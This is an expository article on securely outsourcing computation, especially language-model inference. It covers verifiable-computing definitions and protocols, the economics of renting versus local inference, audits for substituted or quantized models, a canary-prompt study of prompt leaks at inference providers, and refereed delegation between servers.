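# Secure outsourcing of computation by proofs, encryption and trusted hardware

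## What it means to outsource a computation securely

Secure outsourcing of computation is a field of cryptography and computer security that deals with a client who pays a provider to run a computation but does not trust the provider to compute correctly or to keep the data private. The client could check the result by redoing the computation, but that would defeat the purpose of outsourcing it. Ordinary encryption would keep the data private, but the provider could not compute on it.

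When a person pastes blood test results into a chatbot and asks what they mean, the text, or prompt, travels over an encrypted connection to the provider's data center, where a server decrypts it and runs a language model on it. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. The answer that comes back doesn't show whether the provider ran the model it advertised or a smaller, cheaper one, or who else has read the blood test. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, describe cloud providers in general as black boxes in which misconfigured machines, corrupted data, failing hardware and deliberate misconduct are unlikely to be detected.

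### What the client can ask for

We write f for the computation, x for the client's input and y for the result the provider returns. For the chatbot, f is the model together with its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training; x is the prompt and y is the answer. The verifier is whoever decides whether to accept y, and may be the client, an auditor or the public.

Completeness means that a provider who follows the protocol always passes the check. Soundness means that, whatever a cheating provider does, the verifier accepts a wrong result only with a stated, small probability. An interactive proof is a protocol in which the verifier questions the provider. Its textbook definition allows the verifier to accept a wrong result with probability up to one half, because repeating the protocol lowers that probability. Forty independent runs lower it to at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a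 trillion.

Soundness concerns only whether the provider computed f correctly. If f is a model that tends to misread blood tests, a provider who runs it faithfully and returns a misreading has still computed f correctly.

Cryptographers define input privacy by a game, which Buchmann, Demirel and colleagues (2016) set out in full in *Overview of Verifiable Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification*. The provider picks two inputs, which must be of equal length in the usual version. The client chooses one at random, encodes it and sends the encoding to the provider, which then guesses which input it was. During the game, the provider may also request encodings of any inputs it likes. The scheme has input privacy if no feasible strategy does noticeably better than random guessing. Every private scheme has to use randomness, because if it always encoded an input the same way,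 the provider could request encodings of its two inputs and compare them with the one it was sent. The scheme may still reveal the input's length, which for a chatbot is roughly the number of words in the prompt. A similar game defines privacy for the answer.

Weight privacy protects the model's owner by ensuring that the client or verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what the outputs reveal. Most of the theory of checking assumes that the verifier knows the program, and Walfish and Blumberg note that proprietary computations break this assumption and need adapted methods. A commercial language model is such a computation. A customer who collects enough of its answers can still train an imitation on them, and no proof or encryption prevents that.

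A scheme is publicly verifiable if anyone can check a result. In a privately verifiable scheme, the client checks results with a secret key, and a provider who obtained that key could forge results. *How to Delegate and Verify in Public* (Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, 2012) illustrates public verifiability with a clinic. A doctor prepares, once, a data analysis that takes a lot of computation. Lab assistants then send patients' data to the provider, and the patients check the results without needing a secret. The assistants and patients all have to trust the doctor's preparation.

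The efficiency requirement is that encoding the input and checking the result must take the client less work than computing f. It does not limit the provider's extra work. Overhead measures that extra work as the ratio of the provider's work with protection to its work without it, and for many schemes it determines whether anyone uses them. Walfish and Blumberg allow one exception to the requirement, for protocols that let the client check a computation it could not run at all. For example, users of a proprietary model cannot run it themselves because they do not have the weights.

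### Curious, malicious and profit-seeking providers

How much protection a client needs depends on what the provider might do. An honest-but-curious provider follows the protocol but tries to learn the client's data. An example is a company that runs exactly the model it promised but keeps every prompt and searches the logs. A malicious provider may deviate from the protocol in any way, even at a loss to itself. *How To Securely Outsource Cryptographic Computations* (Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2005) gives the example of encryption software that works properly until it is given a competing vendor's public key, and then does not encrypt securely.

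The profit-seeking provider falls between the two and cheats when it is profitable. Parno and colleagues point out that cloud providers charge for the effort a job takes, so a provider gains if it occasionally runs a job fast and wrong and sells the saved time to someone else. A check that catches one wrong answer in twenty can be enough to deter such a provider if the penalty is more than twenty times what a single cheat saves, but it does little against a malicious provider who needs to cheat only once.

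Correctness and privacy are independent. A provider can read the blood test, run the right model on it and attach a proof that anyone can check, which gives the client correctness but no privacy. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a provider compute on data without decrypting it, can give the client privacy without correctness. If the client encrypts the blood test this way, the provider cannot read it, but it can still run a cheaper model on the encrypted data or send back a stock reply encrypted with the client's public key. In either case the client decrypts a fluent answer and has no sign that the provider did not run the right model.

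In practice, secrecy can still help ensure correctness. Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya distinguish unintelligent failures, such as a bug that affects every thousandth call, from intelligent ones, in which the provider looks at the input and decides whether to fail. Hiding the input rules out intelligent failures, but the client still needs a check to detect unintelligent ones.

### The four algorithms

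Gennaro, Gentry and Parno (2009), in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing*, introduced the definition that later work builds on. Their scheme consists of four algorithms and needs only one message in each direction per input. The security parameter, λ, is a number that sets how hard the scheme is to break.

- KeyGen(F, λ) → (PK, SK). The client runs this once for the function F. The public key PK encodes F and goes to the provider; the client keeps the secret key SK.
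- ProbGen(SK, x) → (σₓ, τₓ). For each input the client makes a public encoding σₓ, which it sends, and a private value τₓ, which it keeps for the check.
- Compute(PK, σₓ) → σᵧ. The provider works on the encoded input and returns an encoded output.
- Verify(SK, τₓ, σᵧ) → y or ⊥. The client turns the encoded output into the result y, or gets the symbol ⊥, which means "reject".

Soundness is defined by an attack in which a provider has PK, chooses as many inputs as it has time for, and sees their encodings. The provider then returns a forged output for one of these inputs, x, and wins if Verify gives a value that is neither ⊥ nor F(x). The scheme is secure if every provider with feasible computing power wins with only negligible probability, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c as λ grows.

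Gennaro and colleagues met this definition with a garbled circuit, a technique that Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. KeyGen writes F as a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and assigns two long random strings to every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts each gate so that a provider who holds one string for each input wire can recover exactly one string for the output wire. The provider works through the gates and returns the strings it finds on the circuit's output wires. Each string encodes one bit of the answer and also serves as proof of that bit, because to pass off a 1 as a 0 the provider would have to guess a long random string it has never seen.

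A garbled circuit on its own is safe for only one input. A second input would give the provider both strings for some wires, which would let it forge a result. Gennaro and colleagues therefore have ProbGen encrypt the input strings homomorphically, under a fresh key for each input, and the provider evaluates the garbled circuit on the encrypted strings. One run of KeyGen can then serve many inputs.

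The client has to spread the work of KeyGen over many inputs, because KeyGen takes time proportional to the size of the whole circuit, while the time for Verify depends only on the length of the output. If KeyGen takes as much work as 50 runs of F, and ProbGen and Verify together take a hundredth of a run, a client with one input does about 49 runs' worth of work more than if it had computed F itself. A client with 51 inputs does 50.51 runs' worth instead of 51 and has begun to save. The work can be spread this way because KeyGen depends only on F, not on the input x. This suits hosted language models well, since the same weights are used for millions of prompts, though every new version of the model needs a new KeyGen. Buchmann and colleagues call a scheme efficient if the client saves work with KeyGen included, and say it has amortized efficiency if the client saves work only when KeyGen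 is excluded.

The secret key creates a weakness that Parno and colleagues call the rejection problem. A provider that learns which results the client accepted and rejected over many inputs can eventually get the client to accept a wrong one. A client who demands a refund for every bad answer reveals this information. The original definition is therefore adequate for a client who stops at the first rejection. Publicly verifiable schemes do not have this problem because their check uses no long-term secret.

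### Earlier work

The questions behind this definition were more than twenty years old by then. In 1987 Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, described a player A who wants f(x) but lacks the power to compute it, and a player B who will return f(y) for any y that A sends. They called f encryptable if A can disguise x as some y and work out f(x) from f(y), while B cannot infer x from y. One encryptable function is the discrete logarithm, which takes a number h to the exponent e for which gᵉ leaves remainder h on division by a given prime. To hide h, A picks a random r, multiplies h by gʳ and sends the product. B returns e + r, and A subtracts r to get e.

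Their main result, however, was negative. If f is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, then A cannot hide everything but the length of x from a single B unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes, collapses. Few complexity theorists expect that to happen. B has unlimited computing power in this setting, so the hiding has to be perfect. Any f that allows such hiding must lie in the class NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly, which roughly means that every input has a short proof of its answer, yes or no, that can be checked using a hint that depends only on the input's length. *Complexity-theoretic limitations on blind delegated quantum computation* (Aaronson, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2017) restates the theorem in modern terms and gives a simpler proof.

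This limit applies only to perfect hiding. Homomorphic encryption avoids it by protecting the data only from a provider who cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems. The theorem also does not rule out private inference. It allows A any running time polynomial in the length of x, which is enough to run a language model, so by the theorem's standards the client could do the work alone.

A client can also get perfect hiding by using more than one provider. According to *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), two providers are enough for any Boolean function if they never collude. If the providers may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate during the protocol, one provider per bit of x is enough.

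Matsumoto, Kato and Imai's 1988 paper dealt with weak devices such as smart cards, which have to make RSA signatures by raising a message to a secret power d. In their scheme, the card writes d as a sum of pieces, each multiplied by a small secret coefficient. It sends the pieces to a faster machine, which raises the message to each of them. The card then combines the results using the coefficients. Nguyen and Shparlinski later broke the scheme, and Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya cite this as a reason to want formal definitions of security.

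The founding result on checking computations, as opposed to hiding them, is in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991). They proved that one can recast any computation whose result has a checkable record so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen parts of the record. The checking time grows with a power of the logarithm of the record's length, and the provider can produce the new record in polynomial time. They described one reliable PC monitoring a group of supercomputers that run unreliable software on untested hardware.

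Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya gave one definition that covers both hiding and checking. A trusted device T sees the inputs but leaves most of the work to untrusted software U. The adversary writes U and supplies some of T's inputs, but cannot communicate with U directly once T starts using it. The pair is secure if a simulator without the hidden inputs could produce anything U learns from helping T, and if the adversary outside learns none of T's secrets either. They used this approach to outsource modular exponentiation, the operation the smart card had struggled with. For an exponent of n bits, the device normally needs on the order of n multiplications. With two untrusted programs, at most one of which misbehaves on more than a negligible share of inputs, it needs on the order of (log n)². For 1,024 bits, that is 100 multiplications instead of 1,024, ignoring constant factors. The device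 catches an error with probability one half, so a program that always errs has about one chance in a thousand of going undetected through ten uses.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

Nearly all of these protocols, and those that followed, compute with whole numbers modulo a prime p, which means they keep only the remainder on division by p after every step. If p = 101, then 60 + 70 is 29, because 130 leaves remainder 29, and 60 × 70 is 59, because 4,200 leaves remainder 59. Dividing by 60 is the same as multiplying by 32, because 60 × 32 = 1,920 leaves remainder 1. Results are never rounded and never exceed p − 1.

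Arithmetic modulo p can hide a secret perfectly. If the client adds a uniformly random r to its secret x modulo p and sends the sum, the provider sees a number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to p − 1, whatever x is. Ordinary addition doesn't hide x perfectly, because a very large sum would suggest that x is large.

It also makes errors easy to catch. Modulo a prime p, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. A verifier can therefore test whether two such polynomials are equal by evaluating both at one random point, and will miss a difference with probability at most d/p. If d is about a million and p is the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, that probability is less than one in two trillion. Many proofs in this field turn a claim about a long computation into a claim that two polynomials are equal, which the verifier then checks at a random point.

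### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value, often 256 bits, so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. A provider that publishes the hash of a model's weights has therefore committed to them, because it cannot later produce other weights that match. If the data must also stay secret, the provider hashes it together with a random string. Otherwise anyone could test guesses against the hash, which is a real danger for short data such as a prompt.

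If the provider hashes all the weights at once, checking any one of them requires hashing them all again. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The provider cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To show that a block belongs to the root, it supplies the neighboring hash at each level. For a billion blocks, that is 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

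A commitment fixes the weights but proves nothing else about them. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the hash to check the commitment. If they are secret, the client knows only that the provider used the same model from one day to the next and for every customer who holds the same commitment.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers.

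Each layer has two main steps, attention and feed-forward. The attention step multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies each token's query entry by entry with its own key and with the key of each earlier token, and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. The softmax function turns a token's scores z₁, z₂, … into positive shares that add up to 1, where the i-th share is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exp(zⱼ). The token's new vector is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. The feed-forward step multiplies each vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Smaller steps in between rescale the vectors.

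After the last layer, one more matrix product gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds. The random numbers used to pick tokens have to count as part of the input x, because otherwise there is no single correct answer to check the result against.

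Matrix products make up almost all of the computation. Multiplying one vector by a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes nearly 17 million multiplications, and a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion additions and multiplications per token. The nonlinear steps, softmax and the activation functions, operate on far fewer numbers. But arithmetic modulo a prime offers only addition, multiplication and division, with no exponentials and no test of which number is larger, so the nonlinear steps can take up a disproportionate share of a cryptographic protocol's work.

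Models also compute with floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after every operation. The order of the additions then affects the last digits, so two honest providers with different chips can return slightly different numbers. A verifier who required exact equality would reject honest work and so violate completeness.

Quantization replaces these numbers with small whole numbers. The program picks a scale s and stores each weight w as the whole number q nearest to w/s. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes 24, which stands for 0.24. Providers quantize to save memory, since 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 at 4 bits. Quantizing changes the answers a little, so a provider who does it without telling the client is running a different f from the one it sold. Cryptographers quantize because their protocols need whole numbers. Modulo a prime p, a negative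 number such as −3 becomes p − 3, and the result is exact as long as every sum stays between −p/2 and p/2. With 8-bit weights and inputs, a sum of 4,096 products is at most 2²⁶ in size, far below half of a 61-bit prime.

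## Why users rent inference, and what a provider gains by cheating

A person who doesn't want a provider to see a blood test could run a language model at home. Few people do, because renting usually costs far less per answer. The price gap comes from the price of memory, providers serving many customers at once, and private machines standing idle. The gap also limits how much protection can add to the price, since a client who could run the model locally for less than the price of a protected answer should do so.

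### Memory, batching and idle time

A model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes, more than most laptops have. The security company Dragos keeps a list of machines for people who want to host models themselves. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026), the cheapest complete machine on the list is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory that costs $6,950.

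Memory speed matters as much as memory size, because the chip must read every weight once for each token it produces. The Spark reads about 273 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 7.8 tokens per second with this model. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 64 seconds. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them faster both on the Spark and on a provider's chips.

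A single request leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. NVIDIA's H100, a data-center chip, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second and performs up to about 1,000 trillion operations per second. For one token of the 70-billion-weight model, reading the weights takes 10.4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds. Providers therefore combine requests from many customers into a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request. With 64 requests, the arithmetic takes 9 milliseconds, which is still less than the reading time, so in the ideal case 64 customers wait no longer than one would.

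If the provider pays $3 an hour for the chip and serves one customer at a time, it produces 96 tokens per second at a cost of $8.68 per million. Serving 64 customers in a batch would ideally raise this to about 6,100 tokens per second, but the chip must also read the stored keys and values of 64 separate conversations, which slows it down. At an assumed 3,000 tokens per second, a million tokens costs the provider 28 cents.

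A private machine also stands idle most of the day. Someone who uses it for an hour a day still pays for the other 23. A provider with customers in many time zones can keep its machines busier by serving some customers while others sleep. Even if the provider's chip is busy only half the time, a million tokens costs the provider 56 cents, which leaves room for a profit at a price of $1.

Suppose a Spark lasts three years and draws 200 watts, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Used for one hour a day, it produces about 31 million tokens in its lifetime, at $227 per million. Buying the same number of tokens from a provider at $1 per million would cost $31. Running one request at a time, day and night, would lower the Spark's cost to $10.49 per million, still ten times the rental price. Only batching brings it close to the rental price, at about $1.31 per million with eight requests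 running at all times. The Spark's price is an actual price from late 2026, while the hourly rate, the rental price and the electricity costs are round assumptions.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the provider's ordinary price, k the factor by which protection multiplies the provider's costs, and c what the client spends on checking. Let L be the cost of computing locally and D the client's expected loss without protection, which is the sum over all harms of each harm's probability times its cost. All amounts of money are per million tokens. If the provider raises its price in proportion to its costs, protected inference costs the client kp + c.

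The client has two alternatives. Computing locally costs L. Renting without protection costs p, plus D in expected losses. Protection is worth buying only if it beats both:

kp + c < L and kp + c < p + D

When the price is tiny next to the possible loss, the second condition is nearly the same as kp + c < D. The rule assumes complete protection, so if a scheme proves that the answer is correct but leaves the prompt readable, the expected loss from leaks must be added to the left-hand side of both conditions. A client who wants a proprietary model can't run it locally at any price, so only the second condition applies.

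How much overhead can a client then afford? The table applies the rule to four cases, with c set to zero.

| Client | Rental price p | Local cost L | Expected loss D | Highest overhead worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user, ordinary documents | $1.00 | $227 | $3.25 | 4.25 |
| Light user, patient records | $1.00 | $227 | $3,250 | 227 |
| Heavy user | $1.00 | $1.31 | $3.25 | 1.31 |
| User of a small model on a laptop | $0.10 | $0.08 | any | none |

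The light user either runs the Spark for an hour a day or rents inference. The first row assumes a 2 percent chance, over three years, of a leak that costs $5,000. The expected loss is therefore $100, or about $3.25 per million tokens, which limits the overhead the client can accept. In the second row the leak would cost $5 million, so the client can accept any overhead until a private machine becomes cheaper.

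The limit on overhead for the heavy user, who keeps eight requests running around the clock, is 1.31 however sensitive the data. More valuable data would give this user more reason to buy machines, but no reason to accept a higher overhead. Heavy users are therefore a poor market for expensive cryptography, even though they have the most data to protect.

The laptop user runs a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. If the laptop's memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second, it produces 25 tokens per second. The user already owns the laptop, so the only cost is electricity, about 8 cents per million tokens if the machine draws 50 watts. At an assumed rental price of 10 cents per million tokens, renting costs more even before the provider adds any protection.

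### The case for local inference

Local inference gives the client privacy and control over the computation with no computational overhead. The client picks the weights and can compare their hash with the one the developer published. Nobody else can quantize them further or keep the prompts. The anoni.net community points out that this holds only if the model runs on the client's own computer. The free programs Ollama and llama.cpp can run open models locally, but Ollama also has a cloud mode that sends the work elsewhere.

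Some governments already make this distinction for their staff. Guidelines that Taiwan's Executive Yuan issued in 2023 bar its employees from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI. They do allow closed models on the government's own premises, depending on how secret the material is, once the environment has been confirmed as secure. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells staff not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms.

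Local inference is private, but its weak point is the quality of the answers. A small model may misread a blood test, for example. A client who needs a model too large for a laptop again has to buy a machine that will sit idle between uses. Dragos advises most teams to self-host only for their most sensitive work.

### What a provider gains by cheating

The simplest way for a provider to profit from cheating is quantization. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte H100s. At 4 bits, it fits on one. A provider who advertises the 16-bit version but runs the 4-bit one saves at least one chip per copy of the model, or about $26,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour. Substituting a model with 8 billion weights would cut the arithmetic almost ninefold, but customers would be more likely to notice.

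A provider that charges a flat monthly fee saves money on every token it leaves out of a reply, while one that charges per token earns more by padding replies. A provider could also drop the early part of a long prompt and bill for the whole prompt, which would save arithmetic and memory.

Prompts can be worth more than the fee for answering them. They can serve as training data, and they often contain passwords, keys to other services and private code. A seller who profits from the prompts can afford to charge less than the computation costs. In the break-even rule, a suspiciously low p may therefore come with a high D.

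### How well customers can detect a substituted model

Random audits can deter a provider from swapping models only if their test detects the swap. An auditor can run a public benchmark through the provider's interface and compare the score with the published one, but this can miss a quantized model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried this test on quantized models using MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The quantized models generally scored so close to the originals that ordinary variation between runs hid the difference.

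If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, its score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so an auditor can't reliably tell a one-point drop from chance. To make that drop twice the standard error, the auditor needs 6,400 questions. If the provider swaps the model on only a quarter of requests, the average drop is a quarter of a point and the auditor needs about 100,000. Auditors rarely have the budget for this, and providers limit the rate of requests.

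A provider can further weaken a benchmark test by recognizing its questions and sending only those to the genuine model. It can also blame a low score on its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens, if it doesn't disclose that setting. Benchmarks work better against crude fraud. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, an auditor can easily catch a provider that claims to serve a leading model but scores below the published results.

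*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, a later method for auditing gateways, the services that pass requests on to model providers. The auditor sends prompts, called probes, and tests whether the replies match the claimed model's usual output. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, the auditor could distinguish the 4-bit version from the 16-bit one only with a probe that draws widely varying answers. That probe had a detection strength of 0.42, and the auditor needed about 72 queries when one request in ten went to the 4-bit version. This is consistent with a 42 percent chance of detecting each swapped reply. Each query would then have a 4.2 percent chance of exposing the swap, and all 72 would miss it about 5 percent of the time.

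A probe with more predictable answers had a strength of only 0.06, too weak to be useful, and even that signal came from differences in reply length. With a 4-billion-weight model, every probe detected the swap. Small temperature changes, which an honest provider may make, did not trigger the audit. Detection therefore depends on the model and the probe, and these quantization tests used much smaller models than most customers pay for.

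### What zero data retention promises

Customers cannot tell by testing the answers whether a provider kept their prompts, because copying a prompt doesn't change the answer. They mostly rely instead on a contract term called zero data retention (ZDR). OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines it as a policy under which a provider does not store the customer's data for any period of time. OpenRouter takes requests through a single interface and passes them on to other companies' models, and its customers can demand ZDR for a single request or for everything they send. Opting out of training is weaker, since it excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them.

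OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps because the law requires it to report them. Providers also want to look for misuse that shows up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system, being tested in August, that would send the company a narrow safety signal without showing it the prompts. The customer would store the data, or hold the encryption keys if OpenAI stored it.

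In mainland China, the law bars providers of public generative AI services from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or unlawfully passing users' records to others.

When companies keep prompts, one mistake can expose many of them at once. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* that a leak at the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents.

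### The Dragos study

In November 2026 Dragos published the results of a large test of what happens to prompts after customers send them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the test. HD Moore is the company's chief research officer and created the well-known security-testing toolkit Metasploit. From July to November, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own fake secrets, called canaries, such as web links, passwords and keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud accounts.

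The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every use. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that because each secret appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. Dragos could then look up the model, route and privacy setting involved. To map the routes, Dragos also put an image link in each request, which exposed the address of any system that fetched the image. It sent slightly faulty requests as well to trace the companies along each route, since each company wraps the next one's error message in its own. Of about two thousand routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

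The method can prove a leak but can't rule one out, because a thief who copies a prompt without using the canary leaves no trace. A login with a canary AWS key is stronger evidence than a visit to a canary link, because an automatic scanner may open a link for harmless reasons, but nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with a stranger's key.

Dragos found attackers inside three providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, for a few brief periods toward the end of October, the attackers took everything Dragos sent to the provider, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some keys within hours, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS as they searched the accounts for stored data and more secrets and tried to create users of their own so they could return. The three providers were also handling real customers'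 requests, and Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.

Some of the keys stolen in the largest breach came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, a retention setting could not have helped, because the attackers had the prompt before the provider decided whether to store it. In the other two breaches, some requests were stolen despite being marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

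Other leaks did not require a break-in. One inference marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found sellers there who offered models at low prices, logged the traffic and read it. Most appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' servers. A separate routing service was sending part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, also reports the researchers' claim that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

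The sellers who only read their logs match the honest-but-curious provider in the formal definitions. The three breached providers are harder to classify, because they may have meant to keep all their promises. The result for the client is the same, and a security definition that allows for a malicious provider also covers an honest one whose machines an intruder controls.

The study's third group of leaks involved a Chinese AI lab. From July to October, its systems opened the planted links in over half of the prompts sent to its models. Among prompts marked for zero data retention or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The same thing happened when the prompts went through American companies that resold the lab's models. Twenty-four days after one request, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app from ByteDance, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai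 opened it within two minutes. Large American providers also opened links again later, one of them more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### OpenRouter's response and MiniMax's reply

On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model. The researchers had flagged some of these providers, and OpenRouter withdrew the status of other endpoints as a precaution. It notified all customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the canary method for regular use and requires validation before it restores an endpoint's status. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers had entered.

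*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) describes an email about the Chinese company MiniMax that OpenRouter had begun sending customers the day before. Someone had opened links from prompts to MiniMax models 40 to 130 hours after the requests. Three other providers, Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, had been forwarding requests to MiniMax, and links in those requests were opened too. When a researcher sent the same test to other models at these providers, nobody opened the links, with one exception. Nobody used the AWS keys planted in the MiniMax prompts.

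Dragos's published study did not name the lab, but the company later identified it as MiniMax, according to a Reuters report summarized in The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). After the link-opening stopped on October 22, the researchers also saw attempts to download private code collections mentioned in prompts to MiniMax.

MiniMax replied on November 24 that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of these requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the links. It also said it had found no sign, in the requests it had checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties. According to The News International, MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the attempted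 code downloads.

The reply concedes the main point, because storing links from a ZDR request is a form of retention. It is less clear whether MiniMax kept whole prompts. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link that appeared on Feishu, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the rest. KBY Technologies takes this as evidence of a stored prompt, but a log of links would also explain it, and the people in the chat may have been staff looking into Dragos's complaint. The attempts to download code are harder to explain as security scanning.

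Several providers have published their own accounts. Together AI told customers in *Security event* that some prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent had published an access key by mistake, and that an intruder used it to download prompt samples the company had kept for testing, including five of the researchers' decoys. Together AI has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. Novita blamed a routing error for sending some requests to MiniMax, and Phala reported that an intruder had taken over an inference server that lacked its full protections.

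In *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, the software developer Rašić (2026) calls the ZDR flag a wish rather than a rule, and argues that there was no security breach, only providers who broke their promises. He is right about the resellers, but the three break-ins contradict him. He advises customers to choose the exact providers they use and vouch for those providers themselves. Dragos recommends the same, because a ZDR setting binds only the first company to receive a request, while every company along the route can read all of it. Buying directly from the company that runs the model exposes the prompt least, though a break-in there would still reveal it. Dragos also suggests that customers plant canaries in their prompts, which at least tells them when a thief has tried to use one.

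## Repeating, refereeing and sampling the work

The simplest way to check a result is to have a second provider run the same job and compare the answers. This costs twice as much as an unchecked result, already more than the heavy user in the break-even table could afford, and it shows the prompt to another company. If the answers differ, the client knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The client could hire a third provider and accept the majority answer, but it would pay three times and have to trust that most of the providers are honest. It could also ask a trusted referee to rerun the job, but then it could have given the referee the job originally.

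### Refereed delegation

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed that a client far too weak to run the whole job can still referee between providers and identify the right answer, as long as one provider is honest. They also built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs. If two providers start from the same input and end with different answers, they must have diverged at some step, and the client only needs to repeat that step.

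Suppose the job takes 1,024 steps. Each provider hashes the full state of its computation at the start and after every step, which gives 1,025 hashes, from state 0 (the input) to state 1,024 (the answer). It builds a hash tree over them and sends the root to the referee, who may be the client. After that, it cannot change any of the states.

The providers agree on state 0 and disagree on state 1,024. The referee asks both for the hash of state 512. If the hashes match, it searches the second half of the job, and otherwise the first half. If the runs diverge at step 700 and stay different, the search goes like this:

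| Question | State | Hashes | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | same | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | different | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | same | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 699 to 700 |

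The referee then gets state 699 from either provider, checks it against the hash they both gave, runs step 700 and hashes the result. A provider whose hash doesn't match is wrong. A job of a million steps would take 20 questions.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machine learning, where one state can fill many gigabytes and one step can be a large computation. In a dispute over training, the referee first finds the training step at which the providers diverged, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix product, whose results differ. The referee runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Since hashing a large model after every step is slow, the providers save hashes only at intervals and rerun the disputed stretch. With 20 checkpoints per round, they rerun less than 6 percent of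 the job. The same method works for inference.

### If no provider is honest

If all the providers return different wrong answers, the referee rejects all but one and accepts that one. If they all return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to settle.

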